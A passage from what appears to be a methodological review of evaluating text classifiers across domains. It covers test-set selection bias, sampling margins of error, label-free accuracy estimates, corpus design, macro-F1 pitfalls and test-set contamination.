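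Choosing with labelled target texts solves this, provided that the final score comes from other target texts. Suppose ten versions each have a true accuracy of 80% and someone tests them on the same 200 texts. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points from chance alone. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the ten would appear to be about 84% accurate. Real versions share many errors, so the bias is smaller, but it remains whenever researchers pick the best source or stopping point on the test set and report that score.

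People who read the target texts before editing a rule-based system's word list have also tuned it on those texts, even if they never ran a training program. In a fair comparison, both systems get the same labelled target texts or neither gets any. Without these texts, rules do relatively well because a trained classifier's thresholds are often badly wrong on a new corpus. A few hundred labels usually help the trained classifier more than the rules.

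### Labelling a sample or estimating without labels

The direct way to find out how a program does on a new corpus is to label a random sample. For an accuracy of p and a sample of n texts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 7.8 points either way with 100 texts, 3.9 with 400 and 2.0 with 1,600. Measuring recall on a rare label takes a much larger sample. If 5% of texts are hateful, a sample of 400 contains about 20 hateful texts, so a recall of 80% has a margin of error of nearly 18 points either way.

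Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the loss without labels. One way is to assume that it grows with the distance between two corpora. Calderon and colleagues measured this distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in the two corpora. For fine-tuned sentiment models, the divergence had a correlation of 0.73 with the target drop and 0.43 with the source drop, which is good enough to help choose between several possible sources. But on four of the seven tasks its correlation with the target drop was below 0.2, and for prompted models it never exceeded 0.26. A distance between texts also can't reflect a change in labelling.

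A second way to estimate accuracy is to average the probabilities the classifier gives its chosen labels, so that an average of 0.85 predicts 85% accuracy. The error in this estimate is at most the expected calibration error, an average gap between probability and accuracy. For encoders trained on another dataset, Piccolo and colleagues found a gap of 20 to 23 points. They reduced it with temperature scaling, which divides the softmax inputs by a constant T, making the probabilities less extreme without changing any label. The gap was still 10 to 12 points when T was fitted on labelled source texts. It was 6 points when T was fitted on labelled target texts, but anyone who has those labels can measure accuracy directly.

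So a hundred labelled texts, with a margin of about 8 points, do better than most of these estimates. Rules have no probabilities to average, but you can check them without labels by measuring the share of texts in which the program finds no listed word. If this is 54%, as it was for SO-CAL on news headlines, most of the program's labels are guesses. A low share is less informative, because the listed words may be present but have the wrong scores.

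### Many small corpora or a few large ones

Suppose researchers can afford to label 4,000 test texts and want to know the average difference between a set of rules and a trained classifier on corpora of some kind. They could take 2,000 texts from each of two corpora or 200 from each of twenty. The standard error of the average difference is roughly

√(τ² / K + σ² / N)

where K is the number of corpora, N the total number of texts, τ how much the true difference varies from corpus to corpus, and σ² about the share of texts that exactly one of the two systems gets right. Let τ be 8.5 points, as it was for Jev and the in-domain encoders, and σ² 0.2. The standard error is then 6.1 points with two corpora, 2.8 with ten and 2.0 with twenty. Nearly all of it comes from the choice of corpora, so many small ones are much better for a general conclusion.

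Small test sets are worse for drawing conclusions about any one corpus, and very small ones can distort macro-F1. In the German and French parts of Universal Joy, the test sets that Piccolo and colleagues used contain one and two texts labelled "fear", respectively. With four classes, "fear" has a quarter of the weight in macro-F1, so a single text can change the score by up to 25 points. Leaving "fear" out raised every system's score on these two test sets by 10 to 19 points.

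The size of a test file can also be misleading. The BRIGHTER test set has 2,862 entries, but every text appears twice. A researcher who didn't notice would report a margin of error about 30% too small. Piccolo and colleagues accounted for the duplicates.

The comparison also depends on how the results are averaged. Piccolo and colleagues found no detectable difference between the best zero-shot models and in-domain encoders when they counted each dataset equally. When they weighted the datasets by number of test texts, the encoders were ahead by a statistically significant 1.3 to 2.2 points. The weighted average depends heavily on GoEmotions, where the encoders had by far the most training data.

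Zero-shot models did worse relative to the trained encoder on datasets with more training texts, with rank correlations between −0.62 and −0.88. The relation was weaker without GoEmotions. Training set size also affects the target drop, because TT is low when the target corpus is small. A classifier trained on another corpus can then have a small or even negative target drop without transferring especially well. Calderon and colleagues therefore gave all the domains in a task the same amount of training text.

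### Test texts that a model has already seen

Most test corpora are public, and a language model may have trained on them, sometimes with the labels attached. If a model is 75% accurate on new texts and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test, it will score 77.5%. That 2.5-point increase is larger than the one-point gap between the best zero-shot models and the in-domain encoders. Memorisation would also make the loss from changing domain look smaller than it is, and Calderon and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why modern models seem so robust.

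Outsiders can seldom check whether a model was trained on the test data. Piccolo and colleagues could exclude SemEval-2018 from XLM-EMO's tests because XLM-EMO's developers had listed their training data, but they couldn't rule out contamination in the commercial models. Strands Decider 2B scored 0.651 on GoEmotions, higher than the three commercial models that beat it on average. Part of its training data is undocumented, so it may have learned from similar texts, or it may just suit that corpus.

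Test-set contamination favours large pretrained models, whether prompted or fine-tuned, over rules. A word list can't memorise a test set, although its makers can take words from one. SO-CAL's lexicon, for example, includes words taken from some of the reviews on which Vilares and colleagues tested it. Such overlap can at least be inspected.

The usual remedy for memorised answers is to test the model on texts written after its training ended. But newer texts also have new subjects and slang, so a lower score may only reflect the change of period. A fixed word list can help distinguish the two causes because it has memorised neither the old texts nor the new ones. If its score falls as much as the language model's, the newer texts are probably just harder. If only the language model's score falls, memorisation becomes a more likely explanation.
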